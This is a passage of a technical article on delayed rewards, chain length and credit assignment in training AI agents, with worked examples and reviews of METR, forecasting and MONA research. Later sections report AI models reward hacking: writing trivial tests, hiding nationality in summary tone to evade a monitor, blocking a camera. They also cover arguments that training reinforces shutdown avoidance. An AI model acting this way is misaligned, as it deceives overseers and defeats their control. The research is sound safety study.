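$$\Sigma + \Pi\,(h + 1/h - 2)$$

where Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π scales the noise from misplaced credit, which disappears at $h$ = 1. The amount of experience needed should then be a fixed part plus a part proportional to $h$. In the experiment, the number of answers it took to reach 99% accuracy closely followed that pattern, with a poorer fit for short horizons and for larger models. Cotra had expected data requirements to rise in simple proportion to her measure. With a fixed part as well, doubling $h$ less than doubles the data until the other part dominates, and Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether that happens in realistic tasks.

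Every answer in this experiment has a chain length of 0, whatever the value of $h$, because no later answer changes the value of naming a digit correctly. So the result measures how much it hurts training to mix unrelated rewards into an action's return, as the monthly sales total does. It is weak evidence about tasks where later decisions do change an action's value, and Hilton and colleagues caution that their setup also removes the need to explore. They found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on the digits with $h$ = 1. A longer horizon is one plausible reason, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

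*Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites the finding to support adjusting the number of turns an agent may take as it becomes more competent. This goes well beyond the finding, because Hilton and colleagues varied how far credit spread without changing the agent's task.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that tested Cotra's forecast using data from 2020 to 2025. The analysis found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That error concerns the supply of computation and does not settle the value of $H$.

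### METR's time horizon

In discussions of current AI models, "time horizon" usually refers to a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for each model, how long a task can be before the model becomes unreliable at it. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

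$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) defines a model's horizon at any success rate $p$ as the task length at which the curve predicts that rate. If β is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR (2026) cautions that the 20%, 50% and 80% figures are not fully independent estimates, because the curve has only two parameters. The same note warns that doubling a model's time horizon does not double the degree of automation.

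This number describes a trained model, whereas delay and chain length describe an action in a task. The task lengths used to calculate it don't measure delay or chain length either, because they are based on how long a person takes, not how long the model takes. A hard mathematics problem may take a person eight hours, but a model can answer it in a single response, with a chain length of 0 and a reward within seconds. A web form may take a person two minutes to fill in but require forty separate, interdependent actions from an agent.

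Human time may still be a rough guide to the number of steps in a task. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) treats METR's longer tasks as sequences of steps, each of which adds to the risk of failure. If a model has an independent 99% chance of completing each step, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. When a single failure ruins the task, the value of an early step depends on all the later ones, and chain length grows with the number of steps that need a separate decision.

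It is uncertain how far that carries over to other kinds of work, such as a furniture sale that depends on a customer's reply three weeks later. METR (2026) says its original tasks were meant to capture skills for research and software engineering, and that it is working to raise the ceiling of what it can measure.

### The measures side by side

The table applies each measure to the opening action of four tasks. It assumes two options per decision, T of at least 3 and no added noise in the umbrella and key tasks. The email is a separate episode, with the success rates used above. For METR's measure, the entry is how long the task takes a human, which can be compared with a model's time horizon.

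| Task | Chain length | Credit assignment length | Effective horizon (gap version) | Cotra's effective horizon length | Task length on METR's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0 | T | 1 | Up to T steps of data per attempt; 1 step if the agent can stop running after its first choice | Time a person needs for T moves |
| Key and door | 1 | T | 3 | Up to T steps of data per attempt; 2 steps if the trainer can skip the idle ones | Time a person needs for T moves |
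| One email, order after three weeks | 0 | 1 | About 9.6 | About 23 subjective hours, for some 1,400 emails | Perhaps ten minutes |
| Forty-message negotiation in an afternoon | Up to 39 | 40 | From 1 to about 40, plus a term for noise | Data from forty messages per attempt, times the number of negotiations needed | Up to four hours |

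## Why a late reward for one action still trains a one-step policy

The sales agent's single email has a chain length of 0, although news of the order takes three weeks to arrive. The wait makes no difference to the average policy update if four conditions hold:

1. The trainer credits each order to the email that won it.
2. None of the agent's later decisions changes how much the email's wording matters.
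3. The trainer calculates the update from the situation, the action and the reward, and from nothing else.
4. Conditions hold steady during the wait. Customers respond as they would if the news came at once, and the policy that receives the update is still the one that wrote the email.

Because no later decision matters, the email's return is just its own reward, $r$. For a customer in situation $s$, the average update over the wordings the agent might choose is then

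$$\alpha \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid s, a] - b(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This expression does not depend on the delay. Suppose the agent chooses equally often between two email wordings, which lead to orders 10% and 15% of the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of choosing the better one. With α = 0.1, the parameter rises by an average of 0.1 × 0.25 × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.00125 per email, whether the orders arrive that evening or three weeks later.

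The agent learns a rule for choosing a wording based on a customer's file. A reward that arrives after three weeks can make the agent very good at choosing wordings that lead to orders three weeks later, but it can't teach the agent how to use the time in between, because nothing the agent does during that time affects the reward.

### How much the wait costs

The wait does slow learning down, because the agent keeps sending its old mix of emails until the first results come in. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, put a limit on this cost. They measure *regret*, the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best single option. Their method takes an ordinary learning algorithm, which needs a result after every choice, and places a queue of results between it and the world:

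1. The ordinary algorithm picks an option.
2. If the queue holds an unused result for that option, the algorithm receives it and picks again.
3. If not, the learner chooses that option in the real world, and repeats it until a result for it arrives.

The method works because one result for an option is as good as another. Joulani and colleagues prove that the results reaching the ordinary algorithm have the same distribution as they would without a delay. The only extra regret comes from choices the learner makes while results are outstanding:

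$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G^*_{i,n}]$$

$R_n$ is the regret after $n$ choices, $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is than the best one, and $G^*_{i,n}$ is the largest number of results for option $i$ outstanding at any one time. If the sales agent sends ten emails a day and every result takes three weeks, at most 210 results are outstanding. The worse wording brings in 0.05 fewer orders per email, so the delay loses at most 10.5 orders in total, however long the agent runs. The better wording would bring in about 550 orders in the first year.

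The proof assumes that each result carries a timestamp, that delays don't depend on outcomes, and that results are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. It covers choosing among a few options rather than training a language model with billions of weights, so the 10.5 orders are an illustration and not a forecast for a real sales agent.

Delay increases regret more if results can follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead. Results for the same option are then no longer interchangeable. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of the learning algorithm, each of which waits for its own result before it chooses again, so each copy sees only a fraction of the data. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices, a constant delay of 210 choices multiplies the bound by √211, or about 14.5. They don't prove that this increase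 is unavoidable when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. Still, the contrast shows that the argument for delay being harmless relies heavily on steady conditions.

### Late rewards and late observations

Unlike a late reward, a delay in observation or execution can do permanent harm. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) covers all three kinds of delay and shows how to convert a sequential decision problem with delays into one without, which differs only in the number of possible states. The conversion relies on the idea that a trainer can collect costs (negative rewards) at a later stage than the one that caused them, "as long as they are discounted properly".

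*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* proves that longer delays in observation or execution lower the highest return any policy can reach. For example, an election forecaster that reads only three-week-old news will miss a scandal that broke last week, however long it trains and even if each forecast is scored at once. If it reads today's news but gets its score three weeks after the forecast, training can still bring it up to the best forecast that today's news allows.

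### Discounting by step or by time

How much a late reward is discounted depends on what the log counts as a step. If an email leads to an order three weeks later, the wait is 504 steps in an hourly log, and at γ = 0.99 the order keeps about 0.6% of its weight. In a daily log the wait is 21 steps, and the order keeps 81%. A log with one row per email has no steps for the wait, so the order keeps its full weight.

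If the reward for every email arrives after the same number of steps, discounting multiplies all the rewards by the same factor. The better wording still has the higher average reward, so the average update moves the policy towards it. With a 500-step delay, the update is about 150 times smaller, so learning is much slower unless the trainer rescales the rewards.

Unequal waits can change which wording the agent learns to use. Suppose a hard sell wins an order from 10% of customers after one week, and a detailed proposal wins one from 15% after eight weeks. If the log has one step per day and γ = 0.99, the hard sell is worth 0.10 × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.093 and the proposal 0.15 × 0.99⁵⁶ ≈ 0.085, so the agent learns the hard sell. If the log has no steps for the wait, the agent learns the proposal. Each policy still makes only one decision, however the wait is logged.

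A late reward has the same effect as a prompt one only if the discount is calculated from the step that produced the reward, not the step when it arrived. For example, if the accounts department takes 28 days to report a sale, that delay should not reduce the sale's weight.

A designer can also discount by elapsed time, using the weight $e^{-\rho\tau}$, where τ is the number of days and ρ is the daily rate. At 1% a day, an order after three weeks keeps 81% of its weight, however many rows the log contains. In the forty-message negotiation, a discount of 1% per message leaves the opening message 68% of the final reward, whether the negotiation takes an afternoon or three weeks. A discount of 1% per day leaves it over 99% if the negotiation takes an afternoon and 81% if it takes three weeks.

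Discounting by time requires a model in which the gaps between events can vary. *A formalism for stochastic decision processes with asynchronous events* (Younes and Simmons, 2004) presents such a model, the generalized semi-Markov decision process, for events that don't follow a common clock.

Time discounting can distort a forecast, though it makes sense if money is worth more when it comes sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability $p$ that something will happen by a deadline and earns $-(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Without discounting, the best forecast for an event with a 50% chance is 50%. Now suppose a yes always comes after 10 days, while a no is certain only after 60. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day, a yes has a weight of 0.90 and a no has a weight of 0.55. The forecast that earns the most on average is then 0.90/(0.90 + 0.55), or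 about 62%. Most language-model training avoids this by setting γ to 1.

### Credit rules that favour recent actions

Credit assignment usually favors recent actions, so a long wait for the reward seems risky. One common method uses an *eligibility trace*, a weight that the trainer attaches to each action and shrinks at every step. A trace that loses 10% per step falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps, so an email followed by 500 answers to other customers gets almost no credit for the order it led to.

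If the trainer matches each order to its email by a reference number and treats each pair as a separate episode, the eligibility trace has no intervening steps over which to decay. If poor record-keeping prevents the match, the update is noisier, as it is with the monthly sales total.

### Outcomes that are still missing

Some outcomes won't be known when the trainer wants to update the model. If these are a random sample, the trainer only loses data, but often they aren't. Suppose the model is asked 100 questions on 1 October of the form "Will this company launch its product by 31 December?" A launch settles the question at once, but a no is certain only at the end of the year. If 30 of the 100 companies will launch, half of them by 15 November, a trainer who updates the model on that date has 15 resolved questions, all with the answer yes. The update pushes the model towards forecasting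 100%, when the correct figure is 30%.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, guarded against this by testing a forecasting model only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, so that both yes and no answers had time to come in. The same care applies to sales, because a trainer who counts every silent customer as a refusal after one week will penalise wording that appeals to slow buyers.

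Another approach is to estimate the final reward from what has happened so far, as Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) did for podcast recommendations at Spotify in *Impatient Bandits*. The reward is the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. They model each listener as getting one recommendation, so the chain length is 0. Waiting for the full reward would mean knowing nothing about a new show for two months, so they trained a statistical model on older shows to predict the 60-day total from the days already observed. Its predictions were fairly accurate after ten days.

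In simulations with real listening data from 200 shows, an algorithm that waited for complete rewards did poorly for the first 60 days and then improved. An algorithm that used partial results did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that receives all 60 days of data immediately. An earlier paper on the method, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), attributes the large gap between the waiting algorithm and the hypothetical one entirely to the delay, since both receive the same complete records.

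Early results are useful only if the trainer knows how they relate to later ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed what their model had learned from older shows, it did about as badly as waiting for the later results. Rewarding the algorithm only for whether a listener came back the next day also worked poorly, because a next-day return was a poor predictor of lasting interest.

### Rewards for an outdated policy

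If the trainer updates the sales agent every day and an order arrives three weeks after the email that led to it, the policy that wrote the email is about 21 updates old. The update formula averages over the current policy's actions, so old emails can skew the result.

Suppose the old policy used the two wordings equally often, and the current one uses the better wording 80% of the time. The gradient is now 0.2 for the better wording and −0.8 for the worse one. Without a baseline, the average of the reward times the gradient over the old emails is

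$$0.5 \times 0.15 \times 0.2 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.8 = -0.025$$

The correct value, for emails from the current policy, is 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.8 = +0.008. The stale data push the agent towards the worse wording because they contain far more successes with that wording than the current policy would produce.

The trainer can correct this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one, which is called *importance sampling*. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the better wording and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the worse one, and these weights bring the average back to +0.008. The trainer therefore has to store the old probabilities with the emails.

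The correction becomes unreliable for long texts. If each of 2,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole answer has become about 440 million times more likely, and a single old answer could outweigh every other update. GRPO therefore applies the ratio to each token separately and limits its effect. In the version Turtel and colleagues used, a good answer stops raising a token's probability once that probability is 20% above its old value. This keeps training stable, but the update no longer exactly matches the one an immediate reward would give. A slower remedy is to leave the policy unchanged until all results from a batch are in.

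### A world that has changed

A late reward reflects the conditions under which the agent acted. If customers wanted discounts in March and fast delivery in June, training in June on orders from March emails will teach the agent to offer discounts. A reward that arrives quickly also goes out of date eventually, but the agent can use it while it still applies.

In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues gave each algorithm 60 podcasts at a time and replaced the oldest with a new one each day, so a show left the list at about the time its first 60-day result came in. Over 340 days, the algorithm that waited for full 60-day results never improved as it had with a fixed list, and it did no better than the one that used only next-day results. The algorithm that used partial results had less than half the regret of either. Spotify later tested the partial-results approach on hundreds of millions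 of users and adopted it for podcast recommendations.

The delay did serious damage here because it left the algorithm without information about the shows it had to choose from, but each recommendation was still a single decision rather than the first step of a plan. Stale policies and missing outcomes similarly make a one-step policy choose worse without making it plan ahead.

### Forecasts scored a day later

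Forecasting is the clearest real case of a late reward for one action. The model gives a probability, and the event then takes its course. (This isn't true if the forecast itself influences the event, or if the trainer scores it against the model's own later forecasts.)

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models on events that haven't happened yet. At 20:00 each day, it issues 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The system stores the whole attempt, including the searches, with the reward left blank. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and replays the stored attempts to update the model.

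The reward is $-(p - y)^2$, the negative of the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasting error where lower is better. This favors honesty about uncertainty. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an average Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for one of 100%.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested the original models and each day's versions on the same 500 questions. Training improved all three models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration (how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen). The trained models also did better on other question formats, such as multiple choice, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search on certain days.

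This is direct evidence that a trainer can store an attempt, add its reward later and still improve the model. It is weaker evidence of how much waiting hurts training, because the wait was only a day and the experiment had no comparison group with immediate rewards. The models could also look up betting odds on the web, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find and copy them.

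Missing outcomes were a large problem even with such a short wait. Over five days, the system couldn't find an outcome at the scheduled time for an average of 35.65% of questions. It discarded those questions without a second attempt, which would leave about 320 of the 500. Some outcomes were slow to appear online, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues describe using longer-delayed outcomes as an open problem.

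### Training on questions that have already resolved

Most forecasting projects avoid the wait by using events that have already ended. They choose events that ended after the model's original training data did, so the outcomes aren't in that data, and they give the model only information from before a chosen date. The forecast event may lie weeks after that date, but the trainer already has the answer and can calculate the reward within seconds. The wall-clock delay therefore doesn't depend on how far ahead the model forecasts.

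Turtel and colleagues used this method with questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and with questions that a language model generated from news. The later *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) treated each forecast as a complete episode and mixed horizons of days and weeks within each batch. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes work by the forecasting company Mantic, whose research agents collected background information on each question before training.

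| Work | Model | Training questions | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.190, with seven forecasts combined |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100 |

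The rows use different test questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show which method is better. In the 2025 test, the trained model beat OpenAI's older model o1, which had a Brier score of 0.202, but not the market prices, which scored 0.151. In Mantic's test, the trained model scored slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro. Without the prepared research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

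None of these projects trained the same model on the same questions with and without a real wait, which would be the most direct test of the argument. But GRPO does the same calculation in both cases, comparing several forecasts of the same question, all made with the same information and about the same outcome. A forecast five weeks ahead may be harder than one two days ahead, and its reward may be noisier, but it involves no more decisions by the model.

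Resolved questions remove the problem of outdated policies, because the model can get its reward before the next update. But they introduce a risk that an article from after the chosen date will get into the training material, where the model can earn a high reward by reading the result. Turtel and colleagues also showed the model each question only once, in chronological order, because they found that repeated passes led it to memorise outcomes.

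They found another problem in how GRPO processes rewards. The standard version divides each reward by the spread of rewards among forecasts of the same question. Trained with this division and no other safeguards, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the distortion mathematically. The spread can depend on which outcome occurred, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others. Discounting by waiting time also weights outcomes unequally, which is why it shifted the best forecast of a 50% event to 62%.

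### Searching before the forecast

A forecaster that does its own research makes several decisions before it answers. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search the web, read pages and look up financial data. The model had up to ten turns per attempt, and the attempt ended when it submitted a probability. Each question resolved between 7 and 90 days after its chosen information date.

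The first search has a chain length of up to 9. A good query helps only if the model then opens a useful page and draws the right conclusion from it. The chain ends when the model submits its forecast, before the wait for the event would begin, so a question that resolves after 90 days doesn't have a longer chain than one that resolves after 7.

The single reward at the end changed the model's behavior in earlier steps. Average searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25, and the model became less likely to repeat a search after empty results. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The trainer had to assign credit among up to ten turns, no matter how far in the future the event was.

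Ye and colleagues also trained a model to search, but asked it to forecast each event on several dates. Their 1,028 training events produced 3,965 forecasting tasks, and the trainer scored every forecast against the event's final outcome. On new questions, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, which puts the scores on a different scale. Spreading probability evenly over the answers scores 0.771. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one.

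In one version, the model starts afresh on each date, so a forecast in March has no effect on a forecast in May. In another, it keeps a notebook, so a useful note in March can improve the forecast in May. The trainer still credits the March actions only with the March score, so the causal chain that counts for training ends in March. Ye and colleagues leave sharing credit across dates to future work. If the trainer added the May score to the return for the March note, that return would depend on how well the model used the note two months later.

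## What changes when the agent's own later actions matter

In the key-and-door task, taking the key is worth $p$, the probability that an agent holding the key later opens the door and earns the reward of 1.

Early in training the agent may open the door only one time in ten, so the key is worth 0.1. Once the agent opens it nine times in ten, the key is worth 0.9. The key's credit has grown ninefold, although the key, the door and the time between them have not changed.

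### How the key's credit grows

If the agent takes the key half the time and α is 0.1, the log-odds of taking it rise by an average of 0.1 × 0.25 × $p$ per episode, which is 0.0025 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.0225 when $p$ is 0.9. For the sales agent's single email, the average rise was 0.00125. That figure doesn't change as the agent gets better at negotiating or keeping notes, because the order doesn't depend on those skills.

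Learning to open the door also depends on the key, since the agent can practise only when it has the key. If $k$ is the probability of taking the key, the expected reward is $kp$. The average update is proportional to $k(1-k)p$ for the key and to $kp(1-p)$ for the door. When both probabilities are 0.1, both expressions equal 0.009, and only one episode in a hundred earns a reward. When both probabilities are 0.5, the expressions equal 0.125, about 14 times as much. For a single decision with a fixed payoff, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the update only 2.8 times as large. Learning a chain therefore tends to start slowly and then speed up.

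The early updates are also noisy. With $k$ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.05. In nine out of ten episodes where the agent takes the key, it fails to open the door. If the trainer uses the expected reward as the baseline, each of those failures makes the agent less likely to take the key again. The success in the tenth episode has a larger effect than the nine failures combined, so the average update still makes taking the key more likely. At $p$ = 0.9, only one in ten of these episodes makes taking the key less likely.

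The average can also have the wrong sign if fetching the key carries a penalty. With a penalty of 0.2, taking the key is worth −0.1 when $p$ is 0.1 and +0.7 when $p$ is 0.9. An agent that starts at the lower skill level learns to leave the key, so it seldom practises on the door. A trainer could get around this by starting some episodes with the key already in the agent's hand.

Longer chains make the effect stronger. Suppose any mistake in the forty-message negotiation loses the sale. If the agent handles each of the 39 later messages correctly 90% of the time, a good opening message leads to a sale only 1.6% of the time. At 99%, it leads to a sale 68% of the time. A good opening message becomes about forty times as valuable because the agent handles the later messages better.

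### Why chains reward keeping access, notes and options

Like the key, many other things an agent can acquire or keep are valuable only for what the agent later does with them. During a three-week negotiation, the sales agent might record that the customer's budget resets in April. The note earns credit if the agent uses it in a later message. Renewing a login to the stock database earns credit if the agent later uses it to check whether the desks are available.

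Keeping an option open can earn credit too. Suppose the agent has one discount to offer, and offering it now would raise the chance of an order by 0.18. Two more customers are due in the same episode. Each has an even chance of being price-sensitive, in which case the discount would raise the chance of an order by 0.30; otherwise it would have no effect. If the agent can't tell the customers apart, waiting gains it 0.15 on average, so it does better to use the discount now. If it can recognise a price-sensitive customer, waiting gains it 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, where 0.75 is the chance that at least one of the two is price-sensitive. Training therefore teaches the agent to hold the discount back, but only after it has learned to offer it to price-sensitive customers.

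Waiting doesn't create these incentives if the agent has no later actions to take. Once the agent has sent its single email, neither a login nor a note can affect whether the order arrives. If someone switches the agent off that afternoon, the order still comes in three weeks later. But switching it off halfway through a negotiation could lose the sale. If shutdowns sometimes happened during training and the agent could prevent them, training on the final sale would reinforce preventing them. The more likely the agent was to close the sale if left running, the stronger this reinforcement would be.

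Training can reinforce these habits only if they sometimes affect reward. If the login never expires, renewing it makes no difference, even in a long negotiation.

### A habit for the task or a general motive

The calculation shows why an agent learns to take the key to this door, but not whether it learns "take the key when there is a door to open" or "take every key". If every training maze has a locked door, the agent earns the same reward under both rules. If some mazes contain useless keys, and fetching one reduces the reward by 0.2, the agent earns less under the second rule and training favours the first. The same ambiguity applies to logins, budgets and staying switched on. A longer chain strengthens the incentive to keep such things during the task, but the variety of training cases determines whether a broader rule would have reduced the agent's reward.

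*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies what can happen when training leaves several goals possible. One of its examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end explained the reward equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

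Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it has learned a goal chosen at random from those that fit its training. Shutting down leads to a final state that the agent visits only once, while carrying on gives access to states that it can visit repeatedly. Such a state counts in the proof if its expected number of visits, discounted by γ per step, is more than 1. For example, if the agent first reaches a state on the tenth step and then stays there, the discounted count is $\gamma^9/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 0.004 at γ = 0.5 and 3.9 at γ = 0.9.

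If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these other states gives a goal that makes continuing better. The swap involves only states the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training equally well. If nine states qualify, goals that favour continuing outnumber goals that favour shutdown by at least nine to one. A higher γ lets more states qualify.

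This proof is about an idealised agent, and its result depends heavily on its assumptions. Real training doesn't pick goals at random, and it may not produce an agent with a single goal. The proof also has no term for the length of the causal chains in training. It gives a reason to expect shutdown avoidance in agents that pursue goals over many steps, but it can't show whether training on long chains produces such agents.

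### Training on one step or many

If the credit for fetching the key comes from later actions, an agent rewarded only for the immediate result of each action should not learn to fetch it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this prediction in *MONA*. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. They call a hack multi-step if earning the reward requires at least two actions, as with the key and the door.

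Farquhar and colleagues split each run into episodes of one action and update the policy on each separately. An overseer's approval replaces the later rewards. In the key-and-door task, an overseer who thinks the key gives a 90% chance of success would award 0.9 as soon as the agent took it. The credit for taking the key would then depend on the overseer's estimate and would not grow with the agent's skill. They prove that if the approval equals the true value of acting optimally afterwards, this one-step training finds an optimal policy.

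They compared it with ordinary training in three environments. Two of them used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. In those two, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward also counted towards the first action.

The model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, and this score had a weight of one tenth. The reward for the code was the fraction of the model's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The instructions described the model as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

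Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. This earned a high reward but a low score on separate, thorough tests. Under one-step training, the model earned less reward but wrote better code. These results held on average over ten runs of each method. The reward weights encouraged this strategy under ordinary training because even losing a fifth of the test score would lower the reward by only 0.02, while passing all the tests instead of half would raise it by 0.5.

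In a loan application task, the model rewrote an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The decision earned +1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 if it didn't. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the label perfectly, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Without nationality, the best possible average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

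Ordinary training raised the model's score above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only one applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances more negatively. Changing nationality across the test applications greatly reduced the model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. With one-step training, the score reached about 0.4, and changing nationality had little effect. The hidden signal is useful only if the later decision responds to it, and one-step training credited the first action only with the monitor's score, so it did not reward the agent for hiding the signal.

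The third environment was a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to push in only one. But the agent could also block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

Here the researchers varied the number of steps optimised together from 1 to the full 50. They used a method that calculates the best policy for each horizon exactly, and based approval on a policy that pushes in only one box. With a horizon of one step, the agent did as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more starting positions. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, blocking the camera took one, two or three of them, and the agent needed a longer horizon to learn to cheat when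 more boxes were required. This is the closest of the results to a direct test of chain length, because cheating appeared once the horizon was long enough to include both the preparation and the reward.

In two of three ordinary training runs on the grid, a neural network learned to block the camera. With one-step training, it learned the intended behaviour, even when it started from a policy that always cheated.

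### What one-step training leaves in place

A further experiment on loan applications shows that removing the agent's own later decisions isn't enough to prevent this kind of hack. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The summary then had a chain length of 0, because the frozen copy was part of the environment. Yet the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the frozen copy's decision. One-step training had prevented the hack only when the approval did not depend on the outcome.

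Daniel Filan raised another doubt when he interviewed Lindner, one of the researchers, for the podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. If the overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, trivial tests get the same reward as thorough ones, so one-step training doesn't discourage them. Lindner agreed that the model's initial habits would then matter. He thought the scoring model probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions covered only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the later reward led the model towards trivial tests, but weaker evidence that one-step training would prevent this under a different overseer.

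None of the three environments in *MONA* varies calendar time. The horizon is measured in steps, and no outcome takes days to arrive. To isolate chain length, an experimenter could fix the delay at one day and vary how many of the agent's decisions during that day affect the outcome. The experimenter could then offer the trained agents a spare login or a way to avoid shutdown, to see whether longer chains had taught them to keep such things. *MONA* includes no test of this kind.

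### When a longer horizon does not help

Optimising more steps together usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. Lindner described an example to Filan in which the agent chooses once between two paths and then collects three rewards. The rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path.

| Path | First reward only | First two rewards | All three rewards |
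|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that counts one reward takes the upper path and ends up with 91, one that counts two takes the lower path and ends up with −91, and one that counts all three takes the upper path again. The researchers constructed this example to show that no general guarantee is possible, and Lindner thought that any guarantee would need assumptions about which environments are typical. The same problem limits the safety argument, since an agent with a short horizon could accidentally take the first step of a long hack if that step happened to bring an early reward.

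In the more realistic programming experiment, ordinary training had the longer horizon and earned more reward, but it produced worse code because the reward was faulty. On the grid, the best horizon depended on the overseer. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to push a box into the hole at all. Lindner recalled that the agent still behaved as intended with horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps, but failed with shorter ones and cheated with longer ones.

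A short horizon is a disadvantage when the reward is right but the overseer's judgement is limited. *MONA* gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players but turned out to be excellent, and an overseer might not have approved it. Filan replied that the commentators seemed to understand the move fairly well once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur to measure how far it could surpass its overseer.

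### Dividing one reward among many steps

Most training of language agents keeps the final reward and its long horizon. Much of the research in 2026 tries to divide that reward more accurately among the steps. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output to PPO's critic that predicts the agent's probability of eventually succeeding. An action gains credit if this probability rises afterward and loses credit if the probability falls.

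The key and the door show how this works. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time and the predictions are accurate. In a successful episode, the changes in predicted success are as follows:

| | Agent opens the door 10% of the time | Agent opens the door 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success at the start | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Change after taking the key | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| Change after opening the door | +0.90 | +0.10 |

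When the agent rarely opens the door, opening it gets most of the credit. As the agent learns to open it reliably, the credit moves to getting the key. GRPO would give both actions the same credit, 0.95 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, before rescaling.

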